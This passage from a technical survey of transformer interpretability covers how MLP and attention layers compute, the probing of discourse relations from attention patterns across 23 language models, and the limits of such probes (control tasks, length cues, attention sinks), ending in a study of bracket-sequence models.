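### Computing a relation at one position

A discourse relation often depends on a combination of two clauses, and attention can collect information from both without computing that combination. For example, "Bob is hungry" or "Bob is full" may be followed by "He goes to the canteen" or "He stays at his desk". Let $h$ be 1 for hungry and −1 for full, and let $g$ be 1 for going and −1 for staying. Suppose an attention head at the last full stop always puts half its weight on each clause, and so collects $m = (h+g)/2$.

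| First clause | Second clause | Relation | Collected by attention, $m$ | After the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hungry | goes | result | 1 | 1 |
| hungry | stays | contrast | 0 | 0 |
| full | goes | contrast | 0 | 0 |
| full | stays | result | −1 | 1 |

A linear function $wm + b$ can't separate results from contrasts, because it gives $b + w$ and $b - w$ for the two results and their midpoint, $b$, for both contrasts. An MLP layer with two neurons can separate them by computing $\max(m, 0) + \max(-m, 0)$, shown in the last column of the table. The attention pattern is identical in all four texts.

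This limit on attention is general. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the attention pattern is fixed, an attention layer's output is a linear function of the normalized vectors it receives. Heads can still compute a relation by changing where they attend, as the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do, and the relation is then visible in the attention pattern.

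### How MLP layers change the balance between tokens

An MLP layer can also change how much each earlier token counts. The vector at "so" already mixes information from earlier tokens when it reaches the layer, which may amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* by extending their earlier norm-based analysis.

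The difficulty is that a nonlinear function $g$ of a sum isn't the sum of the function's values. They therefore used *integrated gradients*, which divide an output among its inputs by adding up gradients on the way from zero to the actual input. If the contributions $c_j$ to a neuron add up to $s$, and $g(0) = 0$, this method gives token $j$ the share

$$c_j\, \frac{g(s)}{s}$$

A neuron thus scales all its contributions by the same factor, but the factor varies between neurons. Suppose "Bob" contributes (−3, 1) to two neurons and "hungry" contributes (1, 2). The sums are −2 and 3. If $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the factors are 0 and 1, which leaves (0, 1) from "Bob" and (0, 2) from "hungry". The nonlinearity has changed which word contributes the longer vector, from "Bob" to "hungry".

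The researchers compared maps of token-to-token contributions before and after the feed-forward network, measuring change as one minus their rank correlation. On 992 Wikipedia passages, the average change per layer was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. They found similar results in other masked models and in OPT, another small decoder. The token pairs whose contributions grew most included parts of the same word and words in a longer expression or name. These increases correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how often the two tokens occur together.

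Later components undid much of the change. The residual connection added a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward output in most layers, and the next normalization shrank a few dimensions in which that output was unusually large. When the researchers ignored the 1 percent of dimensions with the smallest normalization weights, the change fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. So feed-forward layers can reweight context, but in GPT-2 the lasting effect seems fairly small. Both decoders had only about 120 million parameters, and the study didn't look at discourse.

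### MLP layers as stores of facts

The idea that MLP layers store facts goes back to a 2021 paper by Geva, Schuster, Berant and Levy, which described them as key-value memories. The classic MLP formula can be rewritten as a sum over neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_m g(x \cdot k_m)\, v_m$$

where $k_m$ is column $m$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_m$ is row $m$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. This looks like attention, but the keys and values are learned parameters instead of vectors computed from the text. A neuron might respond to "so" and add a vector that favours the beginning of a result.

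In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called *causal tracing* to investigate where GPT models recall facts. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they added noise to the embeddings of "Beats Music", which made the model less likely to answer "Apple". They then patched in one value from a run without the noise and measured how much the probability of "Apple" rose. A rise from 0.05 to 0.30, for example, would be an effect of 0.25. The largest effects came from early MLP layers at the last token of the subject.

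In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with more model families, using 100 facts that each model got right. The results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B matched the earlier pattern. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. A second test seemed to contradict this, because preventing the attention layers from passing on restored information hardly reduced the effect. The researchers concluded that this test hadn't suppressed attention enough, so they instead zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers at a time. Attention again mattered more in the Qwen-based models.

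That doesn't necessarily mean Qwen stores facts in its attention layers. Restoring the attention output at "Music" can bring back undamaged information about "Beats", so a large effect may come from combining the tokens of the name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports an early but secondary contribution from attention in Qwen. In all four models it examines, including Qwen, the main early site is in the MLP layers, and a later site at the answer position depends mostly on attention.

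In *MemoryLLM*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) at Apple separated stored knowledge from computation on context by giving each MLP layer only the current token's embedding, with no information from attention. A layer's output for a token such as "so" is then the same in every text, so a program can look it up in a table. A model of this kind with 737 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 22.08 on web text, compared with 19.73 for a standard model of the same size. MLP layers thus keep much, but not all, of their benefit without access to context.

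Halving these layers' outputs in a model with about 1 billion parameters hurt performance most on tasks that Jaiswal and colleagues classify as recall. The score on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 0.36 to 0.11, while HellaSwag, which they classify as reasoning, fell from 0.37 to 0.33. The contrast is less clear than it looks because Winogrande, another of the reasoning tasks, had almost no room to fall from its starting score of 0.52 (guessing gets 0.50). LAMBADA also isn't purely a test of stored knowledge, since the last word can often be inferred from the passage.

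### Summaries at commas and full stops

Punctuation marks can serve as relay positions. For example, a comma may hold a summary of the clause before it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) tested how much a model relies on such summaries. The test used short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both get an invitation to a gala, and the model, Pythia-2.8B, must predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous".

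The researchers kept all attention patterns fixed so that the model couldn't attend less to a comma they had changed. They then replaced the heads' value vectors with those from a story with the opposite preferences. Changing the vectors at the phrases and their commas reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75 percent. Changing only the phrases reduced it by 38 percent and changing only the commas by 37 percent, so the two commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them.

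The model relied more on the summaries when the preferences were further back in the text. When the preference ended in a full stop and the next words were relevant, changing the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each preference, it had 1.15 times the effect.

The result also held on real film reviews. The researchers selected reviews that contained commas and that the model classified correctly, then removed the direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment. Removing it everywhere lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent (guessing would get 50), and removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82 percent.

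Not every model relies on punctuation this much. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, such as whether Harry is round if he is tall and tall people are round. One layer at a time, they zeroed either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of 12 layers of GPT-2, in 1 of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of Gemma.

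Even the GPT-2 result partly reflects the question mark at the end of the puzzle, where a decoder would normally prepare its answer. The better evidence for summaries comes from copying in, from another puzzle, the vector at the first full stop. In the DeepSeek model, this transferred the other puzzle's information about 20 percent of the time in most layers but about 60 percent in layer 4. In Gemma, it had almost no effect.

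### Relations and answers in the residual stream

A position can hold an abstract pattern as well as a mood. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share the pattern ABBA but no words. They trained probes on what each layer added to the stream at the last position. Probes trained on one vocabulary could recognise the patterns in the other, and did so best in the middle layers. Each addition combines the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so the result doesn't show which of them computed the pattern.

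In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated stored vectors as sums of words paired with grammatical roles. By editing the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could make a network behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. A stored vector can therefore include the link between an adjective and its noun, and the model can use that link without attending to either word again.

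Attention may no longer be needed once the residual stream holds an answer. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) had a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters add two numbers, and copied vectors from one sum into another. Up to layer 16, copying the vectors at all positions except the last transferred the first sum's answer about 99 percent of the time. From layer 17 on, copying only the last position's vector always transferred it.

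Yan then set all attention outputs to zero from a chosen layer onward. When this covered layers 18 to 32, the model still got at least 99.9 percent of the sums right. Starting at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero. The model needed attention to bring the numbers together, but it could finish the last 15 layers using only the residual stream, MLP layers and normalization. The heads in those layers still produce attention patterns, and a probe might decode something about the sum from them, even though the model doesn't need them for the answer.

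### Training models with parts frozen or left out

Freezing part of a model during training tests what learning in that part is needed for, because the rest of the model can adapt. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models with some weights frozen at their random starting values. They froze the MLP layers in one version and the query and key matrices in another. In a third, they replaced the attention pattern with fixed random numbers that were the same for every text.

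| Version | Finding a value in a list | Memorizing random pairs | Judging reviews | Log perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 2.78 |
| Frozen MLP layers | 100% | 19% | – | – |
| Frozen queries and keys | 97% | 69% | 90.9% | 3.07 |
| Fixed random pattern | 11% | 67% | 92.6% | 3.73 |

Finding a value in a list requires an attention pattern that depends on the text, but the query and key matrices don't need to be trained. Random matrices still produce different patterns for different texts, and the model can learn vectors that make these patterns useful. Memorizing pairs depends most on the MLP layers. The version with frozen MLPs had half as many trainable parameters as the standard model, and it also stored less per parameter (1.13 bits, compared with 2.98).

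A probe trained on attention patterns can miss information that the model uses. The model with the fixed attention pattern classified 92.6 percent of the reviews correctly, but a probe trained on its patterns would learn nothing about the reviews, because the patterns were the same for all of them.

Ndubuaku and colleagues went further and left out the MLP layers. Removing them from a 20-layer model reduced its size from 87 to 24 million parameters and raised the loss by 0.47 nats, making perplexity about 1.6 times as high. But a model with 20 attention-only layers and a standard 4-layer model with the same number of parameters had losses only 0.006 nats apart after 105 billion training tokens. This held for two pairs of runs, while in a third the standard model's training became unstable.

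Most of the attention-only model's shortfall was on tokens with little useful context, where it had to rely on stored knowledge. On SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages, it scored 74.2 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for the standard model. When trained on ordinary web text, it was 0.040 nats worse. The researchers had predicted this because such text requires more stored knowledge.

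Attention layers can perform much of the computation usually done by MLP layers if they are given the MLP layers' parameter budget. That doesn't mean they do so in standard models, and the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards. An attention-only model also has to do its nonlinear computation through attention weights and normalization, so its attention patterns may reveal more about its computation than those of a model with MLP layers.

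### Removing parts of trained models

Removing parts after training has much larger effects, since the model cannot adapt. *First Attentions Last* (2025) reports perplexities above 1,000 in three large models after removing attention layers. Cutting only the direct link from attention to the MLP layer after it did far less damage. The MLP layer still receives what earlier attention layers added to the residual stream, and later layers still receive the new attention output.

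How much a model needs an MLP layer also depends on the position, which an average over all positions would not show. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) tested Gemma-4, which processes text and images, on 80 answers from one task. Switching off the MLPs in layers 19 to 21 raised the loss from 0.653 to 1.331 at text tokens, but only to 0.697 at image tokens. In layers 4 to 6, switching them off at image tokens raised the loss to 1.274.

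*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) zeroed individual heads and whole MLP blocks and attributed 65 percent of the causal contribution to syntactic transformations to MLPs and 35 percent to attention. Such shares are hard to interpret. If "canteen" has a probability of 0.30 when attention brings in information about hunger and an MLP layer links it to food, and 0.05 when either step is missing, then removing either one lowers the probability by 0.25. Each would get half the credit, although neither raises the probability without the other. An MLP share of 65 percent is therefore compatible with attention being the only path between positions.

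### What a probe of attention patterns would miss

A probe trained only on attention patterns can't distinguish two runs with the same attention weights, even if the heads copy very different vectors. In the Pythia experiment, changing those vectors alone changed the preference for one answer by 75 percent. The patterns would show later words attending to a comma, but not whether the comma holds love or hatred of parties. They also wouldn't show the knowledge that connects hunger with canteens, or the relation in the four texts about Bob if an MLP layer computes it.

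Attention patterns may still reveal such a relation indirectly. Once an MLP layer has written it to the residual stream, a later head can use it in a query or key and attend to different positions. Whether this happens depends on the model and the task. If a probe of attention patterns fails to find the relation, the model may therefore still have information about it, and a probe of the residual stream might find it at the position where the MLP layer wrote it.

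## Reading discourse relations from attention patterns

Some early attempts to find discourse in attention patterns looked for the structure of a whole document rather than the relation between two clauses. They used Rhetorical Structure Theory, one of the four frameworks whose labels Eichin and colleagues later merged. Annotators using this theory divide a document into clause-like units, then join neighbouring units until one tree covers the whole text.

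### Trees built from attention

Xiao, Huber and Carenini (2021), in *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers*, trained transformers to summarize news articles and then built discourse trees from the models' attention. The models turn each discourse unit into a single vector before the units attend to each other, so a head's pattern has one row per unit instead of one per token. An algorithm then searches for the tree in which units with high mutual attention are close together.

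A text might, for example, contain the three units "Bob is hungry", "he goes to the canteen" and "because it is cheap". The attention between units, averaged over both directions, might be 0.2 for the first and second, 0.6 for the second and third, and 0.1 for the first and third. Joining the last two units first scores 0.6, and attaching "Bob is hungry" to the pair adds the average of 0.2 and 0.1, for a total of 0.75. Joining the first two units first gives 0.2 + 0.35 = 0.55. The algorithm therefore joins "he goes to the canteen" with "because it is cheap" first.

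Xiao and colleagues found most of the discourse information in a single head of each model, and the same head worked best on news, repair instructions and a collection of mixed genres.

Huber and Carenini (2022), in *Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models*, applied the method to two general-purpose models, BERT and the encoder of BART, an encoder-decoder model. They built a tree from every head and compared it with human annotations of 38 newspaper articles. The table shows how many of the tree's groups of units were right and, once each tree was converted into links between units, how many units had the right parent.

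| Source of the tree | Groups | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as linking each unit to the one before | 9.3% | 40.4% |
| Summarizer trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles | 21.4% | 20.5% |
| Summarizer trained on New York Times articles | 24.0% | 15.7% |
| BERT with random, untrained parameters | 25.5% | 13.3% |
| BERT, best head | 35.7% | 45.3% |
| BART encoder, best head | 39.1% | 41.7% |
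| Parser trained on human-made trees | 72.0% | 71.2% |

The summarizers compare well with the fixed rule on groups, but an untrained BERT scored slightly higher than either of them. Training raised BERT's score by 10 points on groups and 32 on links. Still, its best head beat the fixed rule on links by only 5 points, and a head that mostly attended to the neighbouring unit would score about as well as the rule. Picking the best of BERT's 144 heads also inflates the result.

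The same few heads still gave the best trees after fine-tuning on other tasks, such as judging reviews or answering questions. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) extends this work to conversations.

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) probed the vectors in the residual stream instead of the attention patterns. They tested seven models on seven discourse tasks in four languages. BART did best overall, but only in its encoder. The layers with the most discourse information differed a lot from model to model.

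None of this work on trees addressed the type of relation between units. A tree can show that "he goes to the canteen" is linked to "Bob is hungry", but not whether going to the canteen is a result of being hungry or contrasts with it.

### Seventeen relations in thirteen languages

Eichin and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the relation between two given text spans. Their data came from DISRPT, a benchmark that combines 26 datasets in 13 languages and contains 224,281 annotated relations, just over half of them in English.

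The datasets use different labels for the same relation. For example, the condition in "if the velocity increases, then the pressure falls" is labeled "condition", "conditional", "contingency-condition" or "Contingency.Condition", depending on the dataset. Mapping the datasets' labels to 17 shared classes made it possible to train one classifier on all the data, but the mapping loses some distinctions and carries over disagreements between the datasets.

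The researchers probed 23 decoder-only models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, BLOOM and Aya families. They ran each document through a model in one pass, or in overlapping windows if it exceeded about 4,000 tokens. A relation's attention weights could therefore depend on the text around the two spans.

### Three numbers per head

Spans differ in length, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs every time. Eichin and colleagues solved this with *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in a region of the attention pattern. For spans $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $s_1$ earlier in the text, each head supplies three numbers:

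$$D_1 = \max_{i,j \in s_1} a_{ij}, \qquad D_2 = \max_{i,j \in s_2} a_{ij}, \qquad C = \max_{i \in s_2,\; j \in s_1} a_{ij}$$

$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the largest weights within each span, and $C$ is the largest weight from the second span back to the first. All three exclude weights to or from tokens outside the two spans.

Here is an invented pattern for "Bob is hungry, so he eats", shortened to four words and preceded by a start token. The spans are "Bob hungry" and "so eats".

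| Position being updated | start | Bob | hungry | so | eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | | | | |
| Bob | 0.7 | 0.3 | | | |
| hungry | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | | |
| so | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| eats | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The largest weight within the first span is 0.3, and the largest within the second is 0.2. The largest weight between the spans is 0.5, from "so" to "hungry". The head's features are therefore (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). They would be the same if the 0.5 were the weight from "eats" to "Bob", because pooling does not record which words the largest weight connects.

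The paper's "attention scores" are very probably weights from after the softmax, though it doesn't state this. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, this widely used library returns attention weights from after the softmax, and getting scores from before it would have required extra code that the paper doesn't mention. Since softmax weights sum to 1, the 0.3 that "so" puts on the start token in the example leaves at most 0.7 for the two spans. The surrounding text therefore affects the features even though the pooling ignores its columns.

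A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $3LH$ features per relation, or 3,072 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. The features go into a small neural network with 512 hidden units, which outputs a score for each class. Eichin and colleagues trained this network five times for each language model and averaged the results.

They also compared several ways of building the features. These are the accuracies for three of the largest models:

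| Features | Aya-23-35B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within spans only ($D_1$, $D_2$) | 45.5% | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Between spans only ($C$) | 53.7% | 53.8% | 55.8% |
| All three | 58.2% | 55.9% | 56.8% |
| All three, averages instead of maxima | 54.2% | 55.6% | 54.4% |
| All three, averages and maxima | 58.4% | 56.1% | 56.1% |

The classifiers in the first row used no weights connecting the two spans, yet they did much better than always answering "elaboration", the most common class, which would be right for 26.6 percent of the test examples. This suggests that they don't recognise a relation only by the link between the two clauses. Part of the reason may be that a connective usually belongs to one of the spans and changes the weights there. The weights within the second span can also reflect the first span indirectly, because earlier layers may already have moved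 information from the first span to the second.

### How well the classifiers did

For comparison, Eichin and colleagues trained DisCoDisCo, which won a 2021 competition on this task. Training adjusts its encoder, which reads the text of both spans. Trained on all the datasets together, DisCoDisCo averaged 47.9 percent across them. The classifier for Llama 3.2 3B already scored higher, at 49.1 percent, and the best one, for Aya-23-35B, reached 58.2 percent.

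The Aya classifier uses only three numbers per head and scored 10.3 points higher than DisCoDisCo, a specialised system, but DisCoDisCo did poorly on the combined data. When the researchers trained a separate version of DisCoDisCo for each dataset, its average rose by 17.8 points to 65.7 percent, and it beat the Aya classifier on 25 of the 26 datasets. Part of the rise may come from the encoders, since the separate versions used different ones, while the combined version used a single small multilingual encoder. The results show that attention patterns contain a lot of information about discourse relations, but not that they are the best source of it.

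A newer result supports the same conclusion. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, fine-tuned a decoder with 4 billion parameters to read the text and name the relation. It averaged 71.3 percent on 38 datasets. They used a different set of 17 labels, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Accuracy grew with model size. In the Llama family it rose from 46.3 percent at 1 billion parameters to 56.1 percent at 70 billion, and in the Qwen family from 42.0 percent at half a billion to 56.9 percent at 72 billion. Larger models also have more heads, which give the classifier more features. Llama 3.1 70B has 15,360 features, five times as many as the 8B model. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, because Aya-23-35B outscored the 70B model with half as many heads. Eichin and colleagues attribute Aya's lead to training in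 many languages. They also point to Phi-4, which officially supports only English and scored 51.6 percent, compared with 54.5 percent for a Qwen model of the same size. BLOOM is an exception, since no version scored above 44 percent despite training on 46 languages.

### Results across languages

The researchers used Aya-23-35B to test whether a classifier trained on one language works on another. For Spanish, the results were:

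| Training data | Accuracy on Spanish |
|---|---|
| English | 49.0% |
| Spanish | 53.7% |
| Romance languages | 56.6% |
| All Indo-European languages | 60.2% |
| All 13 languages | 61.3% |

A classifier trained without any Spanish examples came within 5 points of one trained only on Spanish. The English data is more than 30 times as large as the Spanish data, which helps, but the two languages' attention patterns must also have something in common. Training on all languages together almost always worked as well as or better than training on one, with a gain of 6.9 points for Turkish. DisCoDisCo, however, did better when trained on each language separately.

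Transfer was much weaker between distant languages. The English classifier was right on 24.8 percent of the Basque examples and 22.4 percent of the Thai ones. It also did badly on some related languages, including Italian, whose only dataset is small, where it was right on 16.4 percent.

The classifier trained on Thai scored 86.6 percent on Thai, the best result for any language, although Aya doesn't officially support it. This is probably because the Thai dataset contains only relations with a written connective, and only 12 of Ju and colleagues' 17 labels. Telling connectives apart is much easier than inferring an unstated relation, and learning one language's connectives helps little with another's.

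### Which relations the classifiers confused

Eichin and colleagues published the number of times the Aya classifier gave each label to each kind of relation. The following shares are calculated from those counts.

| Relation | What it expresses | Test examples | Correct | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Further detail | 6,830 | 73% | Structuring |
| Structuring | Lists and alternatives | 3,165 | 59% | Elaboration |
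| Topic change | A new topic or another equal point | 2,461 | 69% | Elaboration |
| Adversative | Contrast or concession | 2,154 | 70% | Elaboration |
| Causal | Cause and effect | 2,070 | 47% | Elaboration |
| Temporal | Order in time | 1,483 | 55% | Structuring |
| Framing | Background or circumstances | 1,111 | 40% | Elaboration |
| Evaluation | A judgment or comment | 1,058 | 38% | Elaboration |
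| Enablement | A goal or purpose | 1,006 | 69% | Elaboration |
| Attribution | The source of a statement | 864 | 91% | Elaboration |
| Topic comment | Question and answer, or problem and solution | 828 | 74% | Evaluation |
| Explanation | A reason or justification | 761 | 24% | Elaboration |
| Contingency | A condition | 749 | 64% | Elaboration |
| Mode | Manner or means | 480 | 49% | Elaboration |
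| Comparison | Similarity | 303 | 17% | Adversative |
| Reformulation | Restatement or summary | 283 | 37% | Elaboration |
| Topic adjustment | Correction or interruption | 40 | 8% | Topic comment |

The easiest relation, attribution, often has an obvious marker such as "she said". Explanation is among the hardest. In one of Eichin and colleagues' examples, the first sentence describes mice in the home as a nuisance and a health hazard, and the second adds that they can cause property damage. No word signals that the second sentence gives a reason for the first, and a reader could easily take it for an elaboration. The classifier labelled more explanations as elaboration (239) than as explanation (180).

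Some errors come from the labels. The classifier labeled nearly half of the comparisons (141 of 303) as adversative, and Eichin and colleagues traced this to the datasets that don't separate similarity from difference. The training labels therefore don't make this distinction consistently, so a classifier can't learn it from them.

Because the class sizes are uneven, a classifier can get decent accuracy by favouring the largest class. To reduce this incentive, Eichin and colleagues weighted each training example in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's size. A mistake on a class with 100 examples therefore counts ten times as much as one on a class with 10,000. The Aya classifier still overused "elaboration", giving that label to 7,411 test examples when the correct number was 6,830. But its accuracy averages about 52 percent when every class counts equally, compared with 6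 percent for always giving the same answer, so class imbalance explains very little of the result.

### How much the classifier learned by itself

A more serious problem is that a probe is itself a trained model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first layer of Eichin and colleagues' classifier has about 1.6 million weights, enough to learn a fairly complicated rule from the training examples. Even if the attention patterns revealed only which connective a text contains, the classifier could do well by learning that "so" usually marks a result and "but" a contrast. The language model would not need to have computed any relations.

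In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. The researcher invents a task with arbitrary answers that a probe can only learn from its training examples. For a probe of parts of speech, for instance, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "canteen" is in class 7, no language model could have learned that from ordinary text. A probe that still gets the right labels must have identified the words and memorized their classes. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as

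$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 60 percent on the real task and 55 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy isn't good evidence about the language model. A probe that scores 58 percent on the real task and 20 percent on the control is more convincing, even though its accuracy is lower.

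A good control for discourse would assign a random class to each connective, or to the first word of the second span, and keep it fixed throughout the data. For example, "so" might be class 12 and "but" class 3. If the probe can learn these classes from the attention features as easily as it learns the real relations, then recognising connectives could account for much of its accuracy. Giving each pair of spans its own random label would be uninformative, because the probe could memorize the training pairs but would do no better than chance on new ones.

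Another useful control is to probe a model with random parameters, as Huber and Carenini did with BERT. This shows how well a probe can do using only the words, their positions and the architecture. Eichin and colleagues reported neither kind of control, so nobody knows how much of the 58.2 percent would remain after subtracting a control's score.

Their comparison of 23 models partly makes up for this. All the classifiers used the same examples and training method, but scores ranged from 38.1 percent for the smallest BLOOM model to 58.2 percent for Aya-23-35B. The number of features doesn't explain the differences well. BLOOM-7B1 has nearly twice as many heads as Llama 3.2 1B but scored 43.8 percent, compared with 46.3. So the best results probably depend on something the models learned in training, though this could be either better recognition of connectives or a better grasp of relations.

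### Connectives, length and distance

Separate results for relations with and without a connective would help distinguish these possibilities. Ju and colleagues give an example of a causal relation without a connective: "I'm so not hungry right now, it's hard for me to think about food." No head can find this link by attending to "because". Eichin and colleagues averaged both kinds together. Their low scores for explanation, which is often left unstated, suggest that the classifiers relied heavily on written signals.

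The features also contain information about the spans' positions and lengths. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, so each weight from position $i$ is $1/i$. If the first span starts at token 101 and the second follows at token 121, then $D_1$ is 1/101, while $D_2$ and $C$ are both 1/121. In principle, the classifier could compute from these values that the first span is 20 tokens long, even though the head has learned nothing.

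A head that always attends to the previous token is even more informative. If the spans are adjacent, the first token of the second span attends to the last token of the first, so $C$ is close to 1; if other text separates them, $C$ is close to 0. Ferrando and Voita's tracing showed that such heads are common and important in language models, so the classifier almost certainly has access to whether two spans are adjacent.

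Taking a maximum also makes $C$ tend to increase with span length, because longer spans have more cells that might contain a large weight. If each cell independently has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 0.5, $C$ has a 22 percent chance of exceeding 0.5 for two spans of 5 tokens and a 98 percent chance for two spans of 20 tokens.

These cues are useful only if relations differ in length and distance, which they probably do. A phrase such as "she said" is short and next to the statement it introduces, while the answer to a question may come many turns later. DisCoDisCo's inputs included the length ratio of the spans, the distance between them and their position in the document. Ju and colleagues found that removing this kind of information from their system made little difference on most datasets, but their system also had the text as input.

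Length and distance could also explain some of the transfer between languages, since a short adjacent span is much the same in English and Spanish. A simple test would be to train a classifier only on lengths, distances and positions and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on attention features. One could also evaluate the existing classifiers on examples matched for these properties. Eichin and colleagues did neither, and they didn't break down their results by length or distance.

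The classifier might also learn to recognise which dataset a text comes from. Attention patterns could show that a text is a Chinese news article or an English chat, and relations have different frequencies in each. This may help a classifier trained on all 13 languages, but not one trained on English and tested on Spanish, so the transfer results are good evidence that recognising the dataset isn't the main explanation.

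### Attention sinks in the pooled features

A single attention sink can set the maximum for a whole region. In the example with "Bob", the start token was outside both spans, so the pooling excluded it. Without a start token, "Bob" would come first in the text and put a weight of 1 on itself, making $D_1$ equal to 1 in every head of every layer. "Bob" would probably also become the sink. If "so" then put 0.8 on "Bob" and 0.1 on "hungry", $C$ would be 0.8 and the weight on "hungry" would not appear in the features.

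Sinks can affect more than the few relations in a long document that involve its first token, because full stops and other delimiters can also be sinks, and they appear throughout the text. When the first span contains a sink, $C$ may indicate whether a head is active or dormant on this text, so it is not a reliable measure of how strongly the spans are linked.

One extreme cell should affect an average less than a maximum. In the example, the mean weight from the second span to the first is 0.2, and the maximum is 0.5. Using averages instead of maxima lowered accuracy by 4 points for Aya-23-35B and by 0.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, so averaging keeps most of the information. But a sink raises a whole column of the attention pattern, so it also affects the average. A cleaner test would be to leave out the sink columns, without rescaling the rest, and retrain the classifiers.

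### Where accuracy peaks

Eichin and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each layer of Aya-23-35B. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15 of 40. In the later layers it fell by 5 to 10 points for the European languages, and by almost half for Thai and Turkish. For Thai, Turkish and Chinese it rose again in the last layer.

Structuring and topic management (a group of three classes that includes topic change) were easiest to recognise around layers 5 to 15, and adversative relations and enablement around layers 10 to 20. Evaluation and explanation were hard to recognise in every layer. Eichin and colleagues conclude that discourse representations are most alike across languages in the middle layers. They connect this with earlier evidence that multilingual models do much of their processing there in a shared concept space close to English.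 The rise in the last layer might come from language-specific features that the model needs to choose a word.

The classifier for layer 12 could do best even if Aya works out discourse relations in a different layer. An MLP might compute the relation in layer 8, but no head's attention might depend on it until layer 12. Or heads in layer 12 might attend differently after "so" and "but" to collect information that the model doesn't combine into a relation until layer 20.

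Accuracy could fall in later layers even if the model still has the information and uses it. MLP layers could be using it, much as Llama 3 finished its sums without attention in Yan's experiment. More heads could also be attending to a sink in those layers, or max pooling could be discarding the weights that contain the relevant differences.

The first layer would be a useful baseline. Its queries and keys come straight from the embeddings, so its attention patterns can reflect only which tokens are in the text and where they are. A classifier's accuracy at that layer therefore doesn't depend on any earlier processing by the model. This makes the improvement from the first layer to the tenth better evidence of processing than the peak accuracy. However, the model could be working out sentence boundaries or grammar in those layers, which would also help the classifier guess the relation.

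## Whether models use the discourse information that probes find

Eichin and colleagues' probes show that attention patterns contain information about discourse relations, but not that a model's predictions depend on that information. The difference is easiest to see in a task simple enough that researchers know exactly what information it requires. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. In a valid sequence such as "( [ { } ] )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The *depth* is the number of open brackets, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each bracket in this sequence. The *distance* between two brackets is the number of steps between them in the tree that the nesting forms.

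The models had two layers with one attention head each. In the harder versions of the task, with 20 to 40 kinds of bracket, they predicted the correct closing bracket at least 99.8 percent of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was 10 or more positions back.

### What the bracket models use

Sharma and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream after the last layer. In the harder versions, the probes explained 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth. Distance was harder to decode, and in the basic version the probe's estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the actual distance.

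To test whether the models used this information, the researchers removed the directions that the probes relied on:

$$h' = h - hP$$

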